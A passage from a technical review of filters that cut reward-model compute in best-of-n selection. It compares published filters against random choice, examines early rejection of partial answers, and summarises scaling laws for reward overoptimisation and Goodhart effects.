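| General | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 79.67 | 5.76 | 6.37 | 79.00 |
| General | Mistral-7B | 70.81 | 7.67 | 8.31 | 80.63 |
| General | Qwen3-32B | 69.07 | 5.82 | 6.43 | 67.78 |

Wang and colleagues' main result is in the second row. On mathematics with LLaMA-3.1-8B, the filter made 19 times fewer calls than full scoring and lost 1.79 percentage points of accuracy, which could be due to chance. But the training sample alone uses 5% of the calls that full scoring makes, so this design could have reduced calls by a factor of 20 at most. After training, the reward model scored only about 75 of the 30,400 answers to the 950 test questions.

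The system returned a random answer to nearly every question. Its answer matched the one full scoring would choose 3.16% of the time, and a random pick from the 32 answers would match it 3.13% of the time.

Two variants of the filter show how accurate random answers are. Wang and colleagues replaced the surface features with embeddings and the single tree with XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small trees. For three of the generators, the filter then skipped scoring on essentially every test question, so the answers were chosen at random. Accuracy was 90.63% for LLaMA, 92.74% for Qwen3-8B and 95.05% for Qwen3-32B. Full scoring improves on that by only about two points. For LLaMA, the original filter answered just five more of the 950 problems correctly than random choice did.

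The 19-fold saving is real, but it comes mostly from how easy the questions were for these generators. A developer with the same questions could have skipped both the filter and the reward model and lost about two points.

Code with LLaMA is a harder test because the reward model makes more of a difference there. A variant that made almost no calls to the reward model after training got 62.92% right, compared with 75.04% for full scoring. The filter got 66.49%, which recovers less than a third of the difference. It chose a working program on 84.56% of the tasks where full scoring did.

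The results also depend on which questions are in the training sample. Wang and colleagues retrained the tree many times on resampled training questions. On general instructions with LLaMA, the reward score averaged 4.95 across the refits, compared with 5.76 in the table, so the average loss against full scoring was 1.42 rather than 0.61. On code with Qwen3-32B, quality held up, but reward model calls rose from 5.60% to an average of 13.65%. The mathematics results barely changed.

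### Why a random subset comes close

The alternative to a filter that needs the least compute is to score a random subset of the answers and return the best one. Wang and colleagues originally reported that this came within 5% of full scoring on mathematics and code with 12% to 50% of the calls. They set the size of the subset at the point where one more answer raised the expected top score by less than 0.1, which can be found only after scoring all 32 answers. Still, a developer could probably do about as well by fixing the size in advance.

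A random subset usually misses the favourite. The chance that m random answers out of N include all of the k best is

(m/N) × ((m − 1)/(N − 1)) × … × ((m − k + 1)/(N − k + 1))

A random selection of m answers out of N includes the highest-scoring answer with probability m/N, so 8 answers out of 32 include it a quarter of the time. The loss in score is much smaller. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 8 averages 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 averages 1.77 and the best of 32 averages 2.07, so scoring 8 answers instead of 32 keeps more than two thirds of the gain with a quarter of the reward model calls.

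The subset can be even smaller when answers are either right or wrong. If 80% of the answers to a problem are right, four random ones include at least one right answer 99.8% of the time, and the reward model then only has to give a right answer the highest score.

Wang and colleagues tested a similar fix for the gate. Where the gate would have returned a random answer, the system scored five random answers and returned the best. On mathematics with LLaMA, it kept 97.73% of the correct answers that full scoring found, up from 93.32%, while calls rose from 5.23% to 19.98% of those full scoring makes. It returned the same answer as full scoring 16.00% of the time, about what five random draws from 32 should give. On code with LLaMA, it kept 94.30% of the correct answers, up from 84.56%, with 23.34% of the calls.

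The random subset also gives a fair way to judge the six settings without a gate. If a filter sends 40% of the answers to the reward model, a random subset of the same size would include the favourite 40% of the time, and a useful filter should do better. Removing the training calls from the published totals gives this comparison:

| Setting | Answers scored on test questions | Favourite kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
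| Mathematics, Mistral-7B | 40% | 55% |
| Code, Mistral-7B | 38% | 36% |
| General, Mistral-7B | 69% | 81% |
| General, Qwen3-8B | 83% | 85% |
| General, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 77% | 79% |
| General, Qwen3-32B | 66% | 68% |

The filter clearly beats random choice in two of the six settings. In the other four, it scores within about two points of random choice, although the decision tree was trained on 59 to 200 scored questions.

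Using one threshold for all questions is probably part of the problem on general instructions. The threshold should pass about 40% of answers, but the reward model scored 66% to 83% of them. This would happen if predicted scores vary more between questions than between answers to the same question. Every answer would then clear the threshold on some questions, and none would on others. In both cases, the reward model scores all 32 answers. Setting a separate threshold for each question would avoid this.

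### Surface features against embeddings

Wang and colleagues also trained the decision tree on embeddings from two models, MiniLM and Nomic. Surface features gave higher quality than each model's embeddings in 11 of 12 settings. Both exceptions were in mathematics, with LLaMA for the MiniLM comparison and Qwen3-32B for the Nomic comparison.

The evidence for surface features is weaker than it looks from the count. For three of the four mathematics generators, nearly all the answers were random draws whichever features the tree used, so the differences are mostly due to chance. On general instructions, surface features scored higher but also used more reward-model calls in seven of the eight comparisons. The evidence is convincing for code, where surface features gave more working programs with fewer calls in seven of eight comparisons.

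The type of predictor matters too. A decision tree tests one number at a time, which suits features like length that are meaningful on their own. An embedding spreads its meaning over hundreds of numbers, and a tree trained on a few dozen questions is unlikely to learn how to combine them. Ridge regression, which weighs all the numbers at once, did better with embeddings on LLaMA's programs. With Nomic it reached 68.81%, compared with 66.49% for the tree with surface features, but it used more than twice as many calls. Embeddings also mainly capture a text's topic, which varies little among 32 answers to the same question.

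Surface features have an advantage in cost that doesn't depend on the predictor. Computing them for 128 answers took at most 0.05 seconds on a processor, compared with at least 1.5 seconds for MiniLM and 16 for Nomic. At that rate, embedding all 32,000 mathematics answers with Nomic would take over an hour, while the reward model needed 18 minutes on a graphics card to score LLaMA's full set. (Embedding would be much faster on a graphics card as well.)

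Surface features can also predict reward scores because reward models respond to them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites studies from 2020 onwards in which reward scores correlate with length regardless of content. The effect may be modest. *PIKA* (2025) measured a correlation of 0.31 between length and reward over 5,000 prompts with five answers each, and the longest answer received the highest reward 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

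### What agreement with the reward model leaves out

The study measures quality on general instructions by the score from UltraRM-13B, the same model that selects the answer. No filter can therefore beat scoring every candidate. Wang and colleagues state that the score measures how well a filter preserves the pipeline's objective and is not an independent measure of helpfulness. A filter that removed answers the reward model overrates would give users better answers, but the study would record a loss in quality.

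Another of their experiments shows that an estimate can closely match the result computed from a model's labels and still be far from the correct result. They ran database queries that add up values over the rows a model has labelled as relevant, then flipped 5% of the labels to imitate model errors. On one query this changed the total by 270%. An estimate from a small sample of rows came within 3.3% of the total with the flipped labels but missed the correct total by 275%. More accurate sampling would not have fixed this, because the error came from the labels.

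For mathematics and code, the study has an independent check, since it compares final answers with the known solutions and runs the programs. The published percentages imply that on mathematics with LLaMA, full scoring chose a wrong answer to 67 of the 950 problems. The filter, which was choosing almost at random, was right on 42 of those 67. It was wrong on 59 problems that full scoring got right, which leaves it 17 behind. A random draw would rarely succeed so often unless correct answers were common among the 32, so the reward model seems to have picked out a wrong answer from many good ones. (Some of the 67 may be correct answers in a format that the automatic check rejected.)

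A bias in the reward model could produce such errors. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K, including the one that Wang and colleagues used for mathematics and code. They took correct answers of about 171 words, had a language model pad them to about 477 words without changing the result, and checked how often each reward model scored them above a wrong answer of ordinary length. Length affected the scores of all five models. An older model gave the padded answers higher scores. Several newer ones, whose developers had trained them not to favour length, gave correct answers lower scores when they were padded, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above them. All five also gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty.

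A decision tree trained on such scores, with length among its features, can also learn the bias. As the worked model showed, the tree's agreement with the reward model would not reveal this. Choosing a random subset does not add to the bias, because random choice does not favor any kind of answer.

### Random choice as a control in training

Developers also use filters to choose what a model trains on. Comparing the filter with random selection there helps show how much of a gain comes from the filter's choices. *MM-DataLoop* (2026) describes a verifier that flagged 9,967 training examples for a model that handles images and text. Removing them raised the average benchmark score by 0.49 points. Removing the same number at random, in three separate runs, raised it by 0.28 points on average. The 0.21-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation of the random runs, which was 0.276,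 so there is little evidence that the verifier's choice of examples mattered.

Other comparisons disagree about whether filters beat random choice. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compared five ways of choosing fine-tuning data by difficulty and found random choice consistently competitive and often the best. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that a filter using signals from the training process consistently beat random subsets, and that models trained on only 5% to 15% of the data often matched those trained on all of it. The amount of data probably explains some of the disagreement. The datasets in *Rethinking Data Selection* were so redundant that half of the data did about as well as all of it, which leaves a filter little room to improve on random choice.

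*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose preference pairs for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. In the online version, the model being trained writes the answers and a judge labels the pairs during training. The filter first picks the prompts on which the model is least certain what to write, then the pairs of answers whose scores, as implied by the model itself, differ most. The control picks pairs at random and uses the same number of labels.

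With GPT-5 as both labeller and evaluator, Qwen2.5-7B beat its starting version 54.7% of the time after training on random pairs and 49.0% of the time after training on filtered pairs. Random pairs also gave better results with the two smaller GPT-5 models as judges. Across the other judges and generators, neither method was consistently better. Each cycle of selection and training took 20 times as long with the filter.

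The filter sometimes seemed to prevent training runs from collapsing. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, with a safety reward model as the judge, the runs with randomly chosen pairs lost an average of 9.55 points on standard benchmarks because some of them collapsed, while the filtered runs lost nothing. They suggest that the filter may reduce variance in fragile settings. But in the same study, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.42 points with the filter and gained 1.11 with random pairs. With three runs per setting, a single collapse can largely determine the average, so I would not count on the filter for protection. The study covers one filtering method and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

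This case also shows what can go wrong when the same reward model labels the pairs and measures the result. In one Gemma-2B run, the trained model ended up giving empty answers to all 16 test prompts, but its win rate according to the reward model was still above 70%.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that did beat random choice of training problems. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method in which a model writes several answers to a problem and learns from the contrast between right and wrong ones, so it learns nothing from a problem if the answers are all right or all wrong. The filter therefore draws 24 problems, predicts the model's success rate on each from the model's internal state, and selects the six closest to 50% plus two random ones for training.

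A filter that keeps eight of every 24 problems also goes through problems three times as fast as ordinary training, which might help by itself. To rule this out, the control trains on eight problems chosen at random from the same 24. With the same number of generated tokens, Qwen3-0.6B scored 1.7 points higher with the filter than with ordinary training, and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.8 points higher. Random choice did not reproduce either gain. The other four models showed no significant gain on the same pool of problems.

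Even this gain was easy to get without the filter. When Singh and colleagues doubled the initial learning rate of ordinary training, it came within half a point of filtered training on both models. On Qwen3-0.6B, training for twice as long shrank the filter's lead from 1.9 points to 0.5. Comparing a filter with random selection can show that it selects something useful, but judging whether it is worth having requires a well-tuned baseline with the same compute.

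At the standard learning rate, the filter raised the share of problems with both right and wrong answers, as intended, by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting, but accuracy rose in only some of them. Difficulty better predicted the accuracy gains, which appeared mostly where the model was likely to fail more than half of the candidate problems. This rule held in five of six tests for which Singh and colleagues had recorded their predictions in advance. When they aimed the filter at a 25% success rate instead of 50%, with the same model and problems, the gain disappeared.

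## Case: discarding answers before they are finished

*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) introduced Speculative Rejection, a faster form of best-of-n that stops weak answers partway through, whereas the decision tree in the previous case took finished answers as input. One reward model scores the unfinished answers to decide which ones the language model will complete, then scores the completed ones to pick a winner, so there is no separate scorer for filtering.

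### How Speculative Rejection works

The method uses idle memory. While a language model writes, the graphics card (GPU) stores data for every token so far, so memory use grows with both the number of answers and their length. Ordinary best-of-n has to leave room for every answer at full length, so most of the memory is empty at the start. On one 80-gigabyte GPU, Sun and colleagues could complete at most 120 answers at once, but the same GPU can start thousands.

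1. The model starts a very large batch, for example 5,000 answers.
2. When memory is nearly full, the reward model scores each answer as far as it has got.
3. The system stops the lowest-scoring fraction, α, which frees their memory.
4. The model continues the remaining answers until memory fills again, and the system makes another cut.
5. Once all the remaining answers are complete, the system returns the one with the highest reward.

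The cutoff at each round is a quantile of the current scores:

cutoff = q_α(s₁, s₂, …, s_b)

Here b is the number of answers in the batch, s_k is the reward for the part of answer k generated so far, and q_α is the value that a fraction α of the scores fall below. With α = 0.5, the cutoff is the median, so each cut halves the batch and the remaining answers can roughly double in length before memory fills again. Five cuts reduce 5,000 answers to about 156.

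### Why the ideal cutoff is unknown

In one example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 1,000 answers to a request for help with hacking into a bank account. A reward model scored each answer after 256 tokens and again at the end. The answer with the highest final score opened with a refusal. It scored 2.92 at 256 tokens and 8.19 when complete. Stopping every answer that scored below 2.92 at 256 tokens would have kept this answer and saved about 85.5% of the tokens.

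Nobody can set that cutoff during generation, because 2.92 is the partial score of the eventual winner, which is known only once all 1,000 answers are finished. A cutoff from an earlier prompt would not help either, because the range of rewards differs greatly between prompts. A quantile cutoff adapts to the range but does not account for where the eventual winner ranks. A median cutoff would also have kept this winner, but it would have saved less than half of the tokens if the answers were of similar length. It would discard the eventual winner on any prompt where that answer's partial score is in the bottom half.

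Sun and colleagues found that partial and final rewards were positively correlated on a sample of 100 prompts. They expect the correlation to vary from prompt to prompt and suggest adapting α accordingly. They say partial scores can be wrong because the text may take an unexpected turn and because reward models are trained on complete answers.

False rejections are even harder to find here than with a filter on finished answers. The reference scorer can rate a finished answer after the filter discards it, but a stopped answer has to be completed first. Each completion is only one of many possible endings, so measuring what was lost by stopping early requires several continuations of each stopped answer.

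### What the method saves

On 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, Speculative Rejection on one GPU reached a reward that best-of-n would need 16 to 32 GPUs to match in similar time. At 120 answers per GPU, best-of-n would have to generate 1,920 to 3,840 complete answers. The generator was Llama-3-8B, and the reward model had 7 billion parameters. The advantage was smaller with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which writes shorter answers and so leaves fewer chances to discard them early.

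Some of the advantage may come from software, because Sun and colleagues built an efficient system for their own method but ran best-of-n with a standard library. The search itself also works well. In a separate test, they replaced the reward with the average probability the language model gave to its own text, which was exactly what they wanted to maximise. With Llama-3-8B, Speculative Rejection reached a perplexity of 1.299, compared with 1.288 for best-of-3840 (lower is better), and ran about 30 times as fast.

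A high reward is not the same as a good answer, so they also asked GPT-4-Turbo to compare each method's answers with those from best-of-120. These are the length-controlled win rates, which adjust for the judge's preference for longer answers:

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-120 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| Best-of-960 | 68.07 | 60.26 | 51.64 |
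| Best-of-1920 | 76.27 | 61.05 | 53.13 |
| Best-of-3840 | 77.21 | 57.91 | 54.01 |
| Speculative Rejection (α = 0.5) | 73.31 | 77.91 | 58.80 |

With Llama-3-8B, best-of-3840 did worse than best-of-1920, although doubling the number of answers can only raise the expected reward. The plain win rate also fell, from 60.57% to 59.19%. Overoptimisation would produce this pattern, but so could chance, because a win rate near 60% from 100 comparisons has a standard error of about five points. The study has no error bars.

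Speculative Rejection's 20-point lead over best-of-3840 in the same column is harder to attribute to chance. It is also strange, since a method that imitates best-of-n with a larger n should find similar answers. Perhaps the early cuts favour answers that are good from the first sentence, and GPT-4-Turbo rates those higher too. But with Mistral-7B, Speculative Rejection did slightly worse than best-of-1920. So the evidence that it finds high-reward answers with less compute is much stronger than the evidence that it finds better answers.

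The same reward model is used to discard partial answers and to choose among the finished ones, so nothing in the method corrects its errors. The partial scores have the same errors as the final scores, plus new ones because part of the text is missing. Using a different model for the final choice would help only if a good answer had not already been discarded.

### Early rejection with process reward models

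A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and sometimes the finished answer too. Developers often use one to guide beam search, which works on N partial solutions, or paths, at a time. After each step, the search keeps the best N/M paths and continues each in M different ways. In *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025) reject paths partway through each step. The process reward model scores only the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of the step, and the language model then completes the step for the best quarter of the paths.

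They claim to prove that the risk of discarding the best path falls exponentially with the length seen. The inequality they derive is

probability of dropping the best path ≤ (N − 1) × exp(−Δ²/4σ²)

where Δ is the smallest gap in expected partial score between the best path and any other, and σ measures the noise. Length does not appear in it. The claim about length needs a further condition, that Δ²/σ² grows in proportion to the number of tokens. This would hold if each token added an independent amount to the score and the best path's tokens were better on average from the very start. After τ tokens, the gap would then be τ times the gap per token, while the noise would have grown only by a factor of √τ.

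Cheshmi and colleagues do use a model in which tokens contribute independently, but they use it to derive the correlation between the partial and final scores. That correlation is √(τ/L), where τ is the length of the partial text and L is the full length. Under this model, a correlation of 0.8 would require seeing 64% of the text.

The inequality also guarantees little in practice. With 64 paths and a gap equal to the noise, the right-hand side is about 49, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering it to 1% would take a gap nearly six times the noise, and the two best of 64 paths are rarely that far apart. The real risk is much lower than the bound suggests, because the search keeps 16 paths and so loses the best one only if at least 16 others overtake it, while the bound covers the chance that even one does.

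The assumptions matter more than the looseness of the bound. The proof holds only if the paths' expected partial scores are in the same order as their expected final scores, which excludes a path that starts badly and finishes best. The final score is also the score at the end of the current step, not at the end of the answer. Cheshmi and colleagues measured correlations of about 0.78 after 32 tokens and over 0.9 after 64. These show how well the process reward model predicts its own score for the complete step, not whether the answer will be right. The risk of losing a good path also grows when the search makes a cut at every step. A path with a 95% chance of surviving each cut has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten.

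The reported savings are large. Early rejection reduced total computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, and by 1.5 to 4 with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Cheshmi and colleagues say that this cost no accuracy, but their detailed results are mixed. This table gives the percentage of correct answers with four paths and the larger scorer:

| Generator and benchmark | Whole step scored | First 32 tokens | First 64 | First 128 |
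| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SAT mathematics | 37.14 | 30.84 | 32.57 | 34.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 46.20 | 39.63 | 42.00 | 45.46 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SAT mathematics | 37.93 | 41.46 | 45.66 | 47.13 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 51.67 | 45.87 | 53.88 | 55.21 |

With Llama, judging after 32 tokens lowered accuracy by more than six points on both benchmarks. On MATH-500, judging after 128 tokens lowered it by less than one point and still cut computation by a factor of about eight. But judging later did not always help. With the smaller scorer and 64 paths, Llama's accuracy on the SAT problems was 44.6% when judging after 64 tokens and 39.5% after 128.

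Qwen usually did better with early rejection than without it. In this search the partial score replaces the score for the whole step, so this gain suggests that the whole-step scores were a poor guide. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that these models often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps, which is one likely weakness here. Part of the cause is the training data, in which even a failed solution may contain many correct steps before its first serious error.

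### Answers that start badly and recover

Cheshmi and colleagues warn that early rejection may discard the best path on tasks where quality only becomes clear late, such as writing code with backtracking. The same problem arises in mathematics with reasoning models, which often revise their long drafts. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which trains process reward models, limits its main analysis to reasoning without backtracking and acknowledges that, with backtracking, a later step can correct an earlier mistake.

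Such revisions are normal in successful answers. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied 6,000 answers by Qwen3-8B to 60 AIME problems. The same model labeled each place where the reasoning retracted or redid something and scored its severity. Between 77% and 84% of the correct answers contained at least one moderate-to-severe backtrack. The first one came at a median of about 2,100 to 2,500 words into the answer, depending on the competition year. A filter that judges answers at 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, would usually act before that first backtrack.

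A backtrack may only recheck a correct result rather than fix an error. Wrong answers also contain more backtracks. About 98% of them had a moderate-to-severe one, the first usually came later (at around 3,500 words), and more of their backtracks came near the end. An early backtrack is therefore a poor reason to discard an answer, and repeated late backtracks are a better one.

Several other studies find that models have trouble recovering from a bad start. In *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025), short flawed openings produced a gap of 19.88 points for a 14-billion-parameter model on a set of AIME problems. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) found that when a model rewrites the end of a flawed solution, it typically continues along similar lines and doesn't fix the error. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes how later reasoning tends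 to justify an early mistake instead of correcting it.

A filter could fit these findings and still lose many correct answers. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers open badly and 5% of those end up correct, while the other 20 open well and 40% of those do. Keeping only the answers that open well raises accuracy from 12% to 40%, but discards 4 of the 12 correct answers. If the reward model can recognise a correct answer, losing those four hardly matters, because eight remain. On a problem with only one correct answer in the pool, the same filter would lose it a third of the time.

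An answer can also start well and fail later. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) took failed answers by Qwen3-4B to AIME problems, cut each at ten evenly spaced points, and had the model continue 16 times from each point. In the examples they show, continuations from the early points often succeeded, but the success rate dropped sharply at a later point. An early score could not have identified these answers as failures, because they had not yet gone wrong. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that some failed answers could still have succeeded from the last valid step.

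### Training the scorer to predict the ending

A filter for unfinished answers should estimate how likely an answer is to succeed rather than how good the text looks so far. Sun and colleagues suggested training reward models to predict the expected final score from any point in an answer. Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related idea in *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*.

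Four reasoning models each wrote the first 2,048 tokens of 64 answers to each problem, and a filter chose eight to complete. Choosing at random leaves the expected accuracy unchanged, so a useful filter has to keep answers that are more accurate on average than the full set of 64. An existing process reward model did this in only 8 of 16 combinations of generator and mathematics benchmark. With GPT-OSS-20B on problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, the answers it kept were right 45.42% of the time, compared with 48.13% for all 64. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the filter had no clear advantage over random choice.

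Bi and colleagues then trained their own scorer, called STOP, which reads the generator's internal state. They labelled each opening by having the generator continue it 32 times and recording the share of continuations that reached the right answer. STOP's survivors beat the full set in all 20 combinations, including those with a science benchmark, and reached 52.92% in the HMMT example. When they retrained the existing process reward model on the same labels, its survivors beat the full set in 11 of the 16 mathematics combinations. Training on these labels therefore seems to account for part of the improvement, and access to the internal state for more of it. Making the labels took 38 to 76 hours on eight GPUs for each generator.

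Even with this scorer, the best share of answers to keep depends on how much of each answer remains to be written. Bi and colleagues fitted a formula for this share. It gives about 10% when a typical answer has 8,650 tokens and the scorer is given 2,048 of them, and about 30% when a typical answer has 12,000 tokens, even though the scorer is given 3,000 and the computing budget is larger. The formula comes from one small model on two benchmarks, so the percentages may not carry over to other models. The direction makes sense, though, because an answer with more left to write has more chances to recover or fail.

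Coding agents, which read, edit and test code over many rounds, may be easier to judge early. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, observed that agents often correct small errors, such as opening an unhelpful file, but rarely give up a wrong theory of what caused a bug. They had a language model write criteria for each task, score unfinished attempts against them, and direct further work to the highest-scoring attempts. With the agent Nemotron 3 Ultra and eight attempts per task, this method solved 67.6% of tasks, compared with 58.6% for choosing an attempt at random and 76.2% for always choosing the best one.

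Nearly half of the possible gain is still unrealised. In a related training experiment with a smaller agent, scores for unfinished attempts agreed with the final tests on only 60.9% of the pairs in which the two attempts had different test results. Yao and colleagues note that some of the disagreement may come from what happened after the cutoff, which no scorer could have taken into account.

### Repairing answers instead of discarding them

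Another option is to keep the useful part of a weak answer. Pu, Xu and colleagues (2026) object in *Selective Regenerative Decoding* that Speculative Rejection permanently loses promising answers with low early rewards. Their method ranks the candidates, keeps the top group, discards the bottom group, and repairs the middle group. To repair an answer, it finds the first checkpoint at which the reward drops, keeps the text before that point, and has the model rewrite the rest with more randomness. Across four benchmarks, the method matched the accuracy of best-of-n with substantially fewer tokens and did better than Speculative Rejection when computation was scarce.

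This rescues answers that start well and then deteriorate. An answer that starts poorly but would have recovered may still be ranked in the bottom group, and the method uses the same reward model to rank answers and to choose where to repair them. The method also depends on rewrites succeeding often enough, which its proof of efficiency assumes.

Training can change how often a model recovers from a weak opening. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes training a model to continue from the openings of wrong answers so that it learns to recover from them. A filter fitted to the model before this training would underestimate how often the new version recovers, and would discard more answers that were going to succeed.

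## What happens to the gold score when a proxy is optimised

Sun and colleagues' comparison of best-of-1920 with best-of-3840 was too small to distinguish overoptimisation from chance. Measuring how quality changes as selection gets stricter takes very many labels, which are expensive to collect from humans. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing human labellers with a large reward model, a design researchers still use.

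### The experiment

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. The experiment went as follows:

1. A 1.2-billion-parameter language model wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions.
2. The gold model scored both answers in each pair, and the one with the higher score counted as preferred.
3. Gao and colleagues collected 100,000 of these comparisons, kept back 10% for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.
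4. They optimised against the proxies, either by best-of-n (in one run up to n = 60,000) or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model's weights to raise its proxy score.
5. The gold model scored the resulting answers.

Gao and colleagues trained the proxies only on which answer won each comparison, not by how much. They shifted and scaled the gold scores so that the scores of the original model's answers had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. As optimisation went on, the proxy scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose, peaked and then fell.

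### The two fitted laws

KL divergence is the average, over the answers that the optimised system returns, of the logarithm of each answer's probability after optimisation divided by its probability before. Gao and colleagues use its square root, d = √KL, and fit one formula to each method.

For best-of-n:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

For reinforcement learning:

gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

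In both formulas, α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how fast the gains erode. The formulas have different shapes, so α and β values are not comparable between the two.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several, not by deriving them. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite.

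For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the original model's answers that score below a given answer. For an ordinary answer, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, each value of u is n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as it is for an ordinary answer. The logarithm of that ratio is log n + (n − 1) × log u. Among the winners, log u averages −1/n, so the logarithm of the ratio averages log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 100, this is 3.6 nats, and every further tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3.

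The derivation assumes that the original model almost never writes the same answer twice. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove that in general the formula is only an upper bound. If a model gives just two answers, each half of the time, best-of-n can move it by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to the true value when every answer is improbable, as with long texts. This does not change the fitted law for best-of-n, because d there is a rescaled n.

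### Where the gold score peaks

The slope of d × (α − β × d) is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at

d = α/(2β)

and the gold score there is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, d = α/β, the gold score is back at 0 and the whole gain has gone. KL is the square of d, so this takes four times as many nats as reaching the peak.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about n = 1,400.

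| n | KL in nats | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 1.22 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

The gold score curve is very flat around its peak. Increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 1,400 raises the score by 0.07, and increasing it further to 60,000 lowers the score by 0.09. With these values, sampling past the peak mostly wastes compute, and losing the entire gain would take about 200 billion candidates.

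With a worse proxy, for which β doubles to 0.4, the gold score peaks at 0.63, at about n = 12. By n = 1,000 the gain is almost gone, and at n = 1,400, where the gold score peaked with the better proxy, it is back to 0. A developer who tunes n with one scorer and then swaps in one that takes less compute could easily end up past the peak.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were more robust. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and β fell as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all proxy sizes and let only β vary. This puts filters at a disadvantage, because a cheap scorer is usually a small proxy.

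More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on a small set for four passes instead of one did not change the gold score, whereas one pass over four times as much data raised it substantially.

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded each one's highest average gold score over values of n up to 8,192. This peak grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Over the whole range, √(log M) increases by only 40%. For the smallest proxies, log M fits about equally well, and both fit far better than growth proportional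 to M or √M.

They also prove a limit for normally distributed gold scores. However cleverly a system uses the comparisons, the gain cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min(KL, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once KL passes the logarithm of the data term, this limit stops rising, so further optimisation has little left to gain. Since KL for best-of-n is close to log n − 1, the theory suggests that the useful number of candidates grows at most about in proportion to M. The construction that Aouad and colleagues use to show the limit is nearly attainable guarantees only growth with √M, so ten times the data might justify anything from three to ten times the candidates.

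The gold scores of the 1.2-billion-parameter and 6-billion-parameter language models peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. The larger model had less to gain from optimisation because its answers started out better.

In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the model close to its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was like stopping training early, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods' curves looked much more alike,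 and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

### Four Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using an existing taxonomy of four mechanisms behind this effect.

The regressional effect occurs when a proxy equals the true value plus noise. Selecting for high proxy scores also selects for positive noise, so the selected candidates are worse than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest available person is probably not the best player.

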